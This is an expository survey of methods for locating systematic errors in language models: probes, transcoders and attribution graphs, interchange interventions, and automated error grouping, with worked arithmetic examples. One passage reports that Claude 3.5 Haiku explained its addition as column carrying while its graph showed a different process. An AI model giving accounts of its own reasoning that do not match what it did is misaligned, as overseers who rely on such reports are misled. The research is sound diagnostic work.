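Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry on a continuous scale and then rounds it down. If $r_j$ is the sum of the $j$th column to the right, the exact value is

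$$\Phi = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_j}{10^j}$$

and the true carry is its whole-number part. Consider the hundreds digit in two sums. In 142 + 263 + 341, the tens column sums to 14 and the units to 6, so $\Phi$ is 1.4 + 0.06 = 1.46. In 147 + 285 + 366, both columns sum to 18, so $\Phi$ is 1.98. The true carry is 1 in both cases, but a small overestimate in the second would turn it into 2 and produce 898 instead of 798.

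If the error in the estimate follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$, then

$$P(\text{wrong carry}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The team estimated $\sigma$ at about 0.05 for its 10-digit problems. At that level, a carry with $\Phi = 1.98$ goes wrong about 34% of the time, and one with $\Phi = 1.46$ almost never does. The formula explained 80% of the variation in the observed error rates. The estimate of $\sigma$ rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five.

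The word "noise" is a little misleading, because the model ran at temperature 0 and would make the same error each time it was given the same sum. The noise is variation between problems with similar values of $\Phi$. These errors are systematic by the definition used here, because they recur where the carry is close to a whole number. The same mechanism might explain the close carries that Bie and colleagues found when models added two numbers, since a column that sums to 9 or 10 puts $\Phi$ near 1.

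The team also tested whether the model uses this scale by pushing activations along the direction from one carry to the next. In the examples shown, wrong answers near a boundary flipped to the correct digit after a push of 0.1 or 0.3, while correct answers far from a boundary took a push of about 0.5 to change. This is good evidence that the direction affects the output, though it comes from only four examples.

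Another experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that carries explain fewer errors than the paper implies. They recalculated each digit from probe readings of the column sum and the carry, then replaced one reading with the true value. With the true carry, the calculation corrected 69% of the wrong digits, which means the column-sum probe was right on about 69% of them. With the true column sum it corrected 65%, so the carry probe was right almost as often. If nearly all the errors came from the carry, we would expect the column-sum probe to be right much more often than the carry probe on these digits. Supplying the true carry did raise overall accuracy more (to 96.0%, against 90.5% for the true column sum), but mostly because of digits the model had got right, which the calculation got wrong more often when it used the carry probe. Wen and colleagues call the carry the main bottleneck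 because of this difference in overall accuracy.

### Predicting the type of error from one run

The studies of keys and carries depended on knowing which value to look for. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, asked whether the activations from one run could predict how a model would answer over many runs. They used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a set of trivia questions called TriviaQA. For each question they sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 and classified the pattern. They then trained a probe for each pattern on the activations from a single answer at temperature 0. The AUROC shows how well each probe separated its pattern from all the others, with 0.5 for guessing:

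| Pattern over 30 answers | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Declines to answer at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Correct at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| A correct and a wrong answer about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| More than 10 different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

The probes could detect when a model was guessing widely, but they had trouble when it kept giving the same wrong answer. A single-run test would be most useful for these repeated errors, because retries don't fix them. Repeated errors include isolated wrong facts as well as flawed procedures.

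The activations were more useful for choosing between answers. When Orgad and colleagues used a correctness probe to pick the best of the 30 samples, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question, including those that Mistral-7B-Instruct usually got wrong but sometimes got right. This method can't help when none of the samples is correct.

The token at which the probe reads the model's internal state also matters. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best place is the word "Hartford". On TriviaQA, reading at the answer instead of at the last token raised the AUROC for detecting Mistral-7B-Instruct's errors from 0.71 to 0.85.

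Later work confirmed that repeated errors are harder to detect, though not impossible. *Too Consistent to Detect* tested whether probes could distinguish errors from correct answers, an easier task than identifying the type of error. AUROC was 0.75–0.86 for errors that the model repeated in every sample and 0.86–0.96 for other errors. Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised the range for repeated errors to 0.81–0.93. In one test with a much larger second model, the best combination gave no weight to the original model's activations.

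*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers a possible explanation. It concludes that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether what it recalls is true. If a model recalls a false association in the same way as a fact, the activations will look much the same.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) gave hard mathematics problems to Qwen3 models and sorted the errors by restarting each failed trace from many of its steps. In a near miss, the model could still reach the correct answer from every step they tested. In other traces, success became very unlikely after one step. They trained a probe to predict from hidden states whether the final answer was correct, and counted a failure as missed if the probe gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being right.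 For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe missed 47% of near misses and 81% of failures with such a step.

Two differently trained probes reading the same layers ranked the two kinds of failure in opposite orders. The first gave the trace with a decisive step a higher score than the near miss in 76% of random pairs, while the second did so in only 40%. The first probe's scores are therefore not enough to conclude that near misses look more wrong inside the model. No single probe located the decisive step better than a rule that used only the length of the trace. Restarting the run currently seems a much better way to find that step.

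### What else a probe might be reading

A probe may read information the model doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed in controlled tests that probes could accurately read a property that a network didn't need for its task. Researchers usually test for this by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes, as Wen and colleagues did.

Such tests often fail. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe detected wrong traces with an AUROC of 0.95, and 0.79 after only the first step, but four attempts to use the signal to correct the errors all failed. Copying activations from correct traces into wrong ones made the output incoherent. The paper concludes that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. This may be right, but an intervention that makes the output incoherent is probably too crude to settle the question. *Detection Without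 Correction* (2026) reports a similar failure and leaves open whether the probe's direction has no causal role or the intervention was badly calibrated.

A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the model's answer to it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes training a second probe, the control, on arbitrary labels. In a test of grammar, for instance, "dog" might always get label 7 and "run" label 2. The activations shouldn't contain these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them. Selectivity is the real probe's accuracy minus the control's. If the real probe scores 95% and the control scores 90%, the 95% is weak evidence about the model.

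This control has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a lookup table is the best solution to the control task, whereas in real grammar a word can have more than one part of speech, as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped sharply when the probe was applied to a randomly initialized network, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

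Testing the probe on arbitrary labels would also miss a shortcut in arithmetic. If the activations contain the three digits in a column as quantities, a linear probe can add them itself, because it computes weighted sums and an ordinary sum is a weighted sum with equal weights. The probe would then output the correct column sum even if the model had never calculated it. The comparison with an untrained network in *Physics of Language Models* helps only if that network doesn't also pass the digits along.

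The best control depends on which shortcut the investigator suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes only recognized how far along a trace an activation was. It shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. The real probes outperformed the shuffled-label controls by an average AUROC of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

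Difficulty and confidence are harder to rule out as explanations for a probe's success. A probe that recognizes hard questions will predict errors fairly well without detecting anything wrong in a particular answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a simple predictor based on features such as question length and number of premises beat every probe that read activations from before the answer when tested on problems unlike those used in training. Subhnil and colleagues' correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.81, but a classifier using only text features reached 0.77 to 0.78. In *Detection Without Correction*, the model's confidence in its output predicted errors better than probes did in every model with more than 410 million parameters.

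Confidence is a particularly poor guide to systematic errors, because a model can apply a flawed procedure with high confidence. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that several standard detectors, such as those based on the probability of the text, were better at predicting whether an answer stayed the same across prompts than whether it was correct. Investigators can reduce this problem by comparing right and wrong answers that have similar confidence and come from similarly difficult questions. They should also report how well a predictor performs without the activations.

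Probes also tend to do worse outside the domain they were trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above chance but rarely beat a method that used only the model's output probabilities. They transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. A probe's good score on trivia is therefore weak evidence that it will work on arithmetic, though it can still be useful within one domain.

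### When the labellers share the mistake

A probe trained to recognize correct answers learns whatever the labellers call correct. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and in 100 of them it makes a mistake that the labellers also believe, so they mark those answers as correct. The better the probe learns from the labels, the more confidently it will approve the mistake, and a probe that agrees with every label will miss all 100 errors. Testing it on new questions won't expose the problem if the same people label them.

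Automatic labels can cause a similar problem. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, an experiment first marked answers as correct if they contained the expected keywords. This rule accepted 15.7% of answers, while two independent language-model judges using a strict definition accepted only 5.5%. Probes trained on the keyword labels learned to predict features of the text that the rule rewarded, but they seemed to detect an internal sign of correctness because they stayed accurate on other problems. Good results on a new dataset are therefore not an independent check if the same rule produced its labels.

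Arithmetic largely avoids this difficulty, because a calculator can supply the labels. For other subjects, one option is a method that doesn't need labels. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) mentions earlier work that searched activations for a logically consistent pattern, on the principle that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Critics questioned whether this finds what the model knows or only the most prominent feature in its activations. The paper's own method compares a model's activations across the options in a multiple-choice question to find the option the model recognizes as correct.

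Methods like these could expose labellers' mistakes if the model has learned the correct answers. They are much less likely to help if the model learned the same misconception from the same kinds of text, because it would represent the wrong option as correct. Labels from a source free of the misconception, such as a measurement or a formal proof, would be a better test.

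## Tracing the computation and changing it

A probe can read a carry from a model's activations, but it doesn't show which parts of the network computed the carry or how they used it. To find out, researchers trace how activations influence one another during a run, then change some of them and check whether the answer changes as expected.

Suppose a model answers 26 to 52 − 38 by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and an investigator thinks she has found the part of the network responsible. If she is right, that part should be active whenever a column has the smaller digit on top, and it should matter little for problems like 58 − 32. Its activity should let her predict wrong answers to new problems. Changing it should correct the errors on all such problems without spoiling answers that were already right. If the change corrects only the run she originally studied,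 the error may have been a one-off slip.

The main studies of language models have each done part of this, mostly on arithmetic.

### Many small rules for one sum

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a model that do arithmetic. They studied four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on questions such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 8B represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it can't simply work through the digits column by column.

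Besides attention layers, models of this kind have multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each token. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, each of which outputs one number.

To see which parts matter, the team used activation patching, running "226 − 68 =" with one part's activations taken from an unrelated question, such as "21 + 17 =". A part is important if the swap makes 158 less likely or 38 more likely. A few components of the attention layers copied the two numbers and the operator to the last token. There, the MLP layers in the second half of the network built up the answer. The team then kept only the important parts and set all the others to their average activations. The model retained about 96% of its normal support for the correct answer, on a scale where 0 is the support left when every part is set to its average. About 200 neurons (1.5%)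 in each of the later layers were enough.

Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the two numbers are equal. Several rules each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they put it ahead. The team calls this a "bag of heuristics". Its sorting program matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule, but a match required an overlap of only 60%, so some of the rules are approximate.

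The team also switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on questions the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other questions fell less. This is good evidence that particular parts of the network affect a describable class of questions. But the team broke correct answers and didn't repair any of the model's own errors.

To learn why Llama 3 8B sometimes fails, the team compared 50 questions that it answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The questions it got wrong had more rule neurons on average, which didn't support the hypothesis that it fails because too few rules apply. However, the rule neurons together raised the correct answer's score slightly less on those questions than on the ones it got right. A neuron may not respond to a question that its rule covers, or it may respond but give the correct answer little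 support.

This explanation adds little to the fact that the model was wrong, because the rule neurons produce much of the correct answer's score and we would expect that score to be low whenever the model makes an error. It would help more to know which neurons raised the wrong answer's score, and whether the same ones do so on other questions. Suppose the neurons for even first numbers don't respond to numbers from 220 to 230. The resulting errors would look isolated in an ordinary test, but they would be systematic, and an investigator who knew about the gap could predict them. If different neurons contributed too little each time, there would be no single part to repair.

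Nikankin and colleagues suggest that improving arithmetic may require changing the training or the network's design, and that adjusting a trained model's activations may not be enough. That seems plausible for this kind of network, because correcting one small rule would help only with the questions that rule covers.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Nikankin and colleagues could describe neurons by simple rules partly because they studied them only on arithmetic. In ordinary text, the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) replaces neurons with units that are easier to interpret.

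The replacement is a transcoder, a network that researchers train to imitate an MLP layer. It receives the layer's input and learns to produce the same output. It has a very large number of units, but training penalizes it for using many of them at once. As a result, each unit, or feature, tends to respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. If $x$ is the layer's input and $y$ its output, a simple transcoder computes

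$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{out}}\,a$$

where $a$ lists the activations of the features and $\sigma$ sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ to make $\lVert \hat y - y \rVert^2$ small while keeping most of $a$ at zero. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the chains of features that a researcher has to follow.

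Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a replacement model, a fairly rough copy of the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in only about half of the cases tested, which excluded the easiest tokens. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore measure the transcoder's error at each layer and token and add it back as a fixed correction. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original output for that prompt.

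An attribution graph is a map of the computation in this corrected copy. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the corrections and the likely output tokens. The strength of the arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of the direct routes from $s$ to $t$. If a feature for "ends in 6" has an activation of 4 and its weight to a feature for "6 plus 9" is 0.5, the arrow has a strength of 2. A feature's input is the sum of the arrows leading to it.

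Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the copy may reach the same output in a different way. Researchers test it by changing some features' activations in the original and checking whether later features and the output change as the arrows predict. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect on the second feature of switching the first one off. When they made the same changes in the corrected copy and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over the following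 layers, so a long chain of arrows is less trustworthy than a short one.

The graph normally shows only active features, so it would not show an error caused by a feature failing to respond. Comparing it with the graph of a similar question that the model gets right can help identify the missing feature.

Holding the attention patterns fixed also hides why the model attended to one token instead of another. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer B to features active on option B but didn't show how the model had recognized 1945 as correct. The same limitation would probably make it difficult to explain Karim and colleagues' experiments with keys, where attention layers contributed to the model's choice of the wrong word.

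The corrections are also a problem because nobody can interpret them. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model processed a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were corrections. A transcoder probably copies the network least accurately on unusual inputs, where models may well make many of their errors.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic announced software that lets outsiders draw attribution graphs for popular open models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs,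 describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Two-digit addition suits this method because researchers can run all 10,000 problems and see which ones activate each feature. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to use two main routes at once. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a "6 plus 9" feature, which leads to features for a sum ending in 5. Together, the routes produce 95.

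To test this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of a group of features' activations, which suppresses the group more strongly than switching it off. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as though it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. The same pattern would give 92 when the features for a number ending in 9 are suppressed, but the model answered 91. They caution against reading much into the exact digits. The evidence that the routes are separate is stronger, because suppressing the last-digit features left the estimate mostly intact, and suppressing the estimate's features did not affect the last-digit route.

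Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for its answer contained the same features as before, for an estimate of the sum and, separately, for its last digit. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a different process. Because the model gave this explanation after it had answered, the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer, as a reasoning trace could.

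The mismatch could mislead an investigator. Suppose the final step picks the number nearest to the estimate that has the right last digit. An estimate of 92 then leads to 95, but an estimate of 89 leads to 85, the same answer as dropping the carry. An investigator who saw the 85 and asked the model about its method would look for a faulty carry in a network that may not compute one. Testing sums that don't need a carry could distinguish the two causes, because a bad estimate could still turn 32 + 51 into 73 or 93, but there would be no carry to drop.

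The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a list of references, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year, 1995, is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded, so its last digit comes from adding 6 and 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

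A fault in such a feature could therefore cause seemingly unrelated errors in sums, tables and citations, just as the pupil's wrong answer to 7 × 8 spoils 17 × 8. Tracing the errors might reveal the connection, which sorting them by topic would probably miss. In this experiment, though, the researchers introduced the fault themselves rather than finding one the model already had.

### Recognizing a faulty step from its graph

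Labelling graphs by hand is too slow for thousands of errors. In research at Meta using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could recognize faulty reasoning steps from the general form of their graphs. They call the method circuit-based reasoning verification in their paper, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*.

The method has four stages. First, they trained a transcoder for each MLP layer, each with 131,072 features, at most 128 of them active at a time, and put the transcoders into the model. Second, they drew an attribution graph for every step of a solution, taken at the step's last token. Third, they pruned the graph and summarized it as a list of numbers, including the number of active features, their strength and layers, how densely the arrows connected them, and the model's confidence in its next token.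 Finally, they trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

The model solved grade-school word problems from GSM8K and two kinds of artificial problem: logical expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not", and arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers. For the artificial problems, the team kept a step only if a program and a larger language model agreed on whether it was correct. For the word problems, the team relied on the larger model alone, so some of those labels are probably wrong. The team discarded everything after the first wrong step in a solution, which avoids counting later errors that the first one caused.

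The table gives the AUROC on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Each column is a kind of problem on which the team tested the classifier:

| Classifier trained on | Logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best competing method | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

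When the team trained and tested the classifier on the same kind of problem, it beat every competing method, including measures of the model's confidence and probes on the model's activations. The probes did surprisingly badly, scoring about 54 on arithmetic. On two of the three kinds of problem, they worked best on the token embeddings, which the network produces before its first layer does any computation. These probes evidently picked up little about how the model reached its answer, so the result doesn't show that graphs are better than probes in general.

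A classifier trained on one kind of problem transferred poorly to the others. On word problems, the classifier trained on logic did worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns in the graph. That is probably right, but the classifier might also be using signs of difficulty that differ between tasks. A classifier trained on all three kinds did nearly as well as the specialized one on arithmetic, slightly better on word problems, and worse on logic.

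High AUROC scores can also make the warnings seem more useful than they are. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, or 120 in every 10,000. To catch 95% of them, the classifier also has to flag 37% of the correct steps. It would flag 114 wrong steps and about 3,660 correct ones, so only 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong. On word problems, the same calculation gives about 8%, hardly better than the 6.6% expected from picking steps at random.

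When the team plotted the graphs' numbers in two dimensions, the incorrect steps formed a dense group inside the range of the correct ones, and some correct steps lay in an area that contained no errors. This suggests that an unusual graph may sometimes be a reason to trust a step, but that lying among the errors isn't enough to show a step is wrong. The plot itself may cause part of the overlap, since reducing many numbers to two can hide differences. The overlap also doesn't show whether the errors are slips, because a flawed procedure that differs from a sound one in a single operation could produce a very similar graph.

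The classifier judges one step at a time, and its training labels were only "correct" or "incorrect", so it can learn that two steps are likely to be wrong without learning whether the cause is the same. To look for shared causes, an investigator could group the incorrect steps by the features that most influenced them, then check whether the steps in a group have something in common, such as a misplaced multiplication, and predict which new expressions will produce the same error.

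Zhao and colleagues traced two errors to individual features. In the first, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 before adding the other 7, and reached 105 instead of 147. The classifier flagged the multiplication, and the graph contained an unusually active last-layer feature that the team associated with multiplication. When the team set this feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 14 and 7 and went on to reach the correct answer.

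In the second example, the model had to evaluate −(5 + 4 × 9). It reached 41 correctly but then computed −1 − 41 and answered −42. When the team strengthened a multiplication feature just before the faulty step, the model multiplied 41 by −1 instead.

Both repairs suggest that the features influence which operation the model performs. They don't show a shared flaw, because the team repaired only one expression in each case. One expression needed less multiplication and the other needed more, so no single adjustment of this kind would fix both. The first repair is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had only an addition and a multiplication left to do, and anything that made multiplication less likely was likely to make it add.

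A better test would start with, say, 100 new expressions of the form $a \times ((b + c) + d)$. If the early multiplications come from a flawed procedure, the feature should be unusually active before most of them and not before correct additions. Suppressing it should correct most errors while making few correct solutions wrong, and suppressing another late-layer feature should have much less effect. If the feature explains the error only in the original expression, the error was probably isolated.

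The computation required is a serious obstacle to such tests. Training the transcoders took 32 high-end graphics processors, and every step needs its own graph. Zhao and colleagues say the method requires orders of magnitude more computation than the alternatives, and they present it as a research tool, not a practical checker. They also analyzed the model with the transcoders inside it, so the features might have different effects in the original network.

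### Swapping one intermediate value

Suppressing a feature tests whether it matters, but many procedures could be consistent with the result. An interchange intervention tests a more specific hypothesis. The investigator writes down an algorithm the model might be using, copies an intermediate value from one run into another, and checks whether the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Suppose a model answers 68 to 23 + 45 and 72 to 27 + 45. If it adds column by column, it must store a carry of 0 in the first run and 1 in the second. An investigator finds the activations that she thinks hold the carry and copies them from the second run into the first. The units digit should still be 8, but the tens digit should now be 2 + 4 + 1, so the answer should change from 68 to 78. If she gets 72 instead, she has probably copied the whole units sum of 12, which supplies both the carry and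 the digit 2.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues built a general theory on this idea in their 2021 paper *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its intermediate values corresponds to some set of activations, and swapping values in the algorithm always gives the same output as swapping the corresponding activations in the network. This is much stricter than requiring the same answers, because the outputs must also match when someone interferes with the computation.

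A flawed procedure makes its own predictions. Suppose the model answers 79 to 24 + 45. It may carry whenever the units add up to 9 or more. Or it may compute the carry correctly but add an extra 1 to the tens when the units digit of the answer is 9. These two rules give the same answer to every two-digit addition, because two digits can't add up to 19. Nobody could tell them apart from the answers, but a swap can:

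| | Correct rule | Carries at 9 | Correct carry, extra 1 when the units digit is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer to 24 + 45 | 69 | 79 | 79 |
| 23 + 45 with the carry from 27 + 45 | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| 23 + 45 with the carry from 24 + 45 | 68 | 78 | 68 |

The carry from 27 + 45 is 1 under all three rules, so copying it shows only where the model stores its carry. The carry from 24 + 45 is wrong only in a model that carries at 9, so copying it changes the answer to 78 only in that model. A change to 78 would show that the flaw is in how the model computes the carry, not in how it later uses it.

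To test an algorithm more widely, an investigator can repeat the swap for $N$ pairs of problems and count how often the network gives the predicted answer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of swaps with the predicted answer}}{N}$$

Choosing the pairs at random can produce a misleadingly high score. About half of all random pairs of two-digit additions have the same carry, so copying activations that have nothing to do with the carry would still score about 50% on a model that adds correctly. The correct rule would score 90% on a model that always carries when the units add up to 9, because that happens in only a tenth of additions, and the flaw would look like a few failed swaps. It is better to concentrate on pairs for which the candidate rules predict different answers, as with the subtraction problems that distinguish one pupil's bug from another.

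She also has to find the right activations. If she tries hundreds of places in the network, a few may produce 78 by chance, so she should test the one she picks on new problems.

Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with features. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered Austin. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same question about Oakland, and the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, at least for this question. The swap differed from a pure interchange because they chose how strongly to activate the new features. Some replacements that weren't American states needed stronger activation.

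A swap could also test whether Claude adds in columns. Suppose a researcher replaces the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "1 plus 2" while Claude is adding 36 and 59. If Claude adds in columns, the units now sum to 3 with nothing to carry, so the answer should be 83. If it combines a last digit with a separate estimate near 92, the answer should be 93. The reported swap, from "6 plus 9" to "9 plus 9", can't distinguish these accounts because both sums produce a carry.

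Swaps can also test a repair. If a model wrongly carries when the units digits sum to 9, copying the carry value from 23 + 45 into 24 + 45 should change its answer from 79 to the correct 69. The same change should work on 31 + 58 and every other addition whose units digits sum to 9. That would repair a whole class of errors, which Zhao and colleagues' two corrected expressions don't demonstrate.

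Even a perfect score may be consistent with several algorithms. Wen and colleagues proposed that Qwen3-4B estimates the carry on a continuous scale and rounds down. On that account, the estimate would be 1.2 for 27 + 45 and 0.8 for 23 + 45. Copying the first estimate into the second calculation changes the answer from 68 to 78, as copying a yes-or-no carry would. Smaller changes to the estimate could distinguish the two accounts. On a continuous scale, 23 + 45 needs an increase of only 0.2 to gain a carry, while 21 + 45, at 0.6, needs 0.4. With a yes-or-no carry, there is no reason to expect the two sums to differ. The distinction matters because the continuous account predicts more errors when the units sum is close to 10.

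Competing accounts may sometimes describe the same computation. In work concurrent with that of Ameisen and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark described addition as separate calculations on repeating cycles of numbers, such as the cycle of last digits. Ameisen and colleagues think their features mostly show high- and low-precision versions of that method, and they accept that features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. An investigator doesn't need to choose between the two descriptions if both predict the same errors and repairs.

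## Searching for flaws nobody has reported

All the tests so far start from a wrong answer that somebody noticed. But a flawed procedure can go unnoticed for a long time if it gives right answers on the inputs people usually try. A program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year is right about every year from 1901 to 2099. It is wrong about 1900 and 2100, so a test made up of recent dates would not reveal the error.

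Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found a similar flaw in Gemma 3 27B. A script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplied a random fraction by max, rounded down and added min. In 26 of 30 runs, the model gave the wrong range for the function, such as 2 to 9 for randomNum(10, 2), which returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, the error occurred in only 1 of 30 runs. The model seems to have inferred the range from the names instead of working through the arithmetic. That usually works, because the standard version of such a function multiplies by max − min, which would give 2 to 9 here.

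### Flawed reasoning behind correct answers

In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) tried to measure how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning. The study collected 10,734 reasoning traces from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, general-knowledge and science questions. Three larger language models scored each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and the step received the majority score. A trace counted as flawed if its steps averaged less than 0.8. By this measure, 50% of Mistral-7B's correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 55% of Llama-3-8B's and 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's.

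The evidence for the score is fairly thin. On a sample of 500 steps, the three judges agreed well beyond chance (κ = 0.657, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement doesn't show that they were right. Advani also trained a small classifier that reproduced the flawed-or-sound labels well, which shows only that the labels are predictable.

The 0.8 threshold also has odd effects. A two-step trace with one partly flawed step averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a five-step trace with one completely wrong step averages 0.8 and passes. Advani chose 0.8 to balance missed flaws against false alarms, but doing that properly requires an independent record of which traces are flawed, and the paper's method section doesn't describe one.

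The results on mathematics are another reason for caution. On average, 55% of the correct answers to grade-school word problems had flawed traces. Those answers can be almost any number, so broken reasoning should seldom reach the right one. Many of the flaws were probably harmless, or the judges were too strict, or the models had memorized some answers. Some traces may also have misdescribed the computation. In Advani's example, a model finds 15% of 80 by writing "80 × 0.2 = 12". The answer is right, but 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the written method can't have produced it. Asking for 15% of 60 would help show whether the model uses the written method, which gives 12, or a sound one, which gives 9.

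The study shows that correct answers from these small models often come with text that other models label as wrong. But the share that would fail on slightly different questions could be much lower than 50%.

### Grouping the errors

When a model has made thousands of errors, an investigator can sort them and look for a group with a common cause. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a language model. For each wrong answer, this model receives the question, any reference answer, and any correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs, checks the wrong answer against each item, and writes a short label for the first major error. It then groups the labels into categories, revises the categories as it processes more labels, and assigns each error to a category. The same steps can divide a category into subcategories.

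This method is called ErrorMap, and ErrorAtlas is the set of 17 categories it produced from about 7,000 errors by 83 models on 35 datasets. The categories include computation errors, unit conversion errors and missing required elements. Missing required elements were among the most common errors, though researchers have seldom studied them. In one case, a model had to find all positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with $a^3 + b^3 + c^3 = 2001$. It found all three orderings of 10, 10 and 1 but gave only one as its final answer.

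These categories describe what went wrong without identifying a procedure that would produce the error. For example, a dropped carry and a miscopied digit would both count as computation errors. The missing orderings could be a slip, or the model might always reduce a list of solutions to one when it writes the final answer. An investigator could test this by asking the model for all the positive integer solutions of $x^2 + y^2 = 25$, which are (3, 4) and (4, 3), and of other equations with several solutions.

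A language model asked to name a pattern will usually name one, whether or not it exists. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues had a second language model check the analyses, and it accepted about 91% of them. It also preferred the assigned category to a randomly chosen alternative 92% of the time, but guessing would score 50%, and a random alternative is often easy to reject. The team also ran a harder test by rewording the analyst's instructions. When they compared 100 pairs of labels by hand, the two labels named different errors in 25% of the pairs. A single label is therefore weak evidence about the cause of a single failure, although the common categories were more stable.

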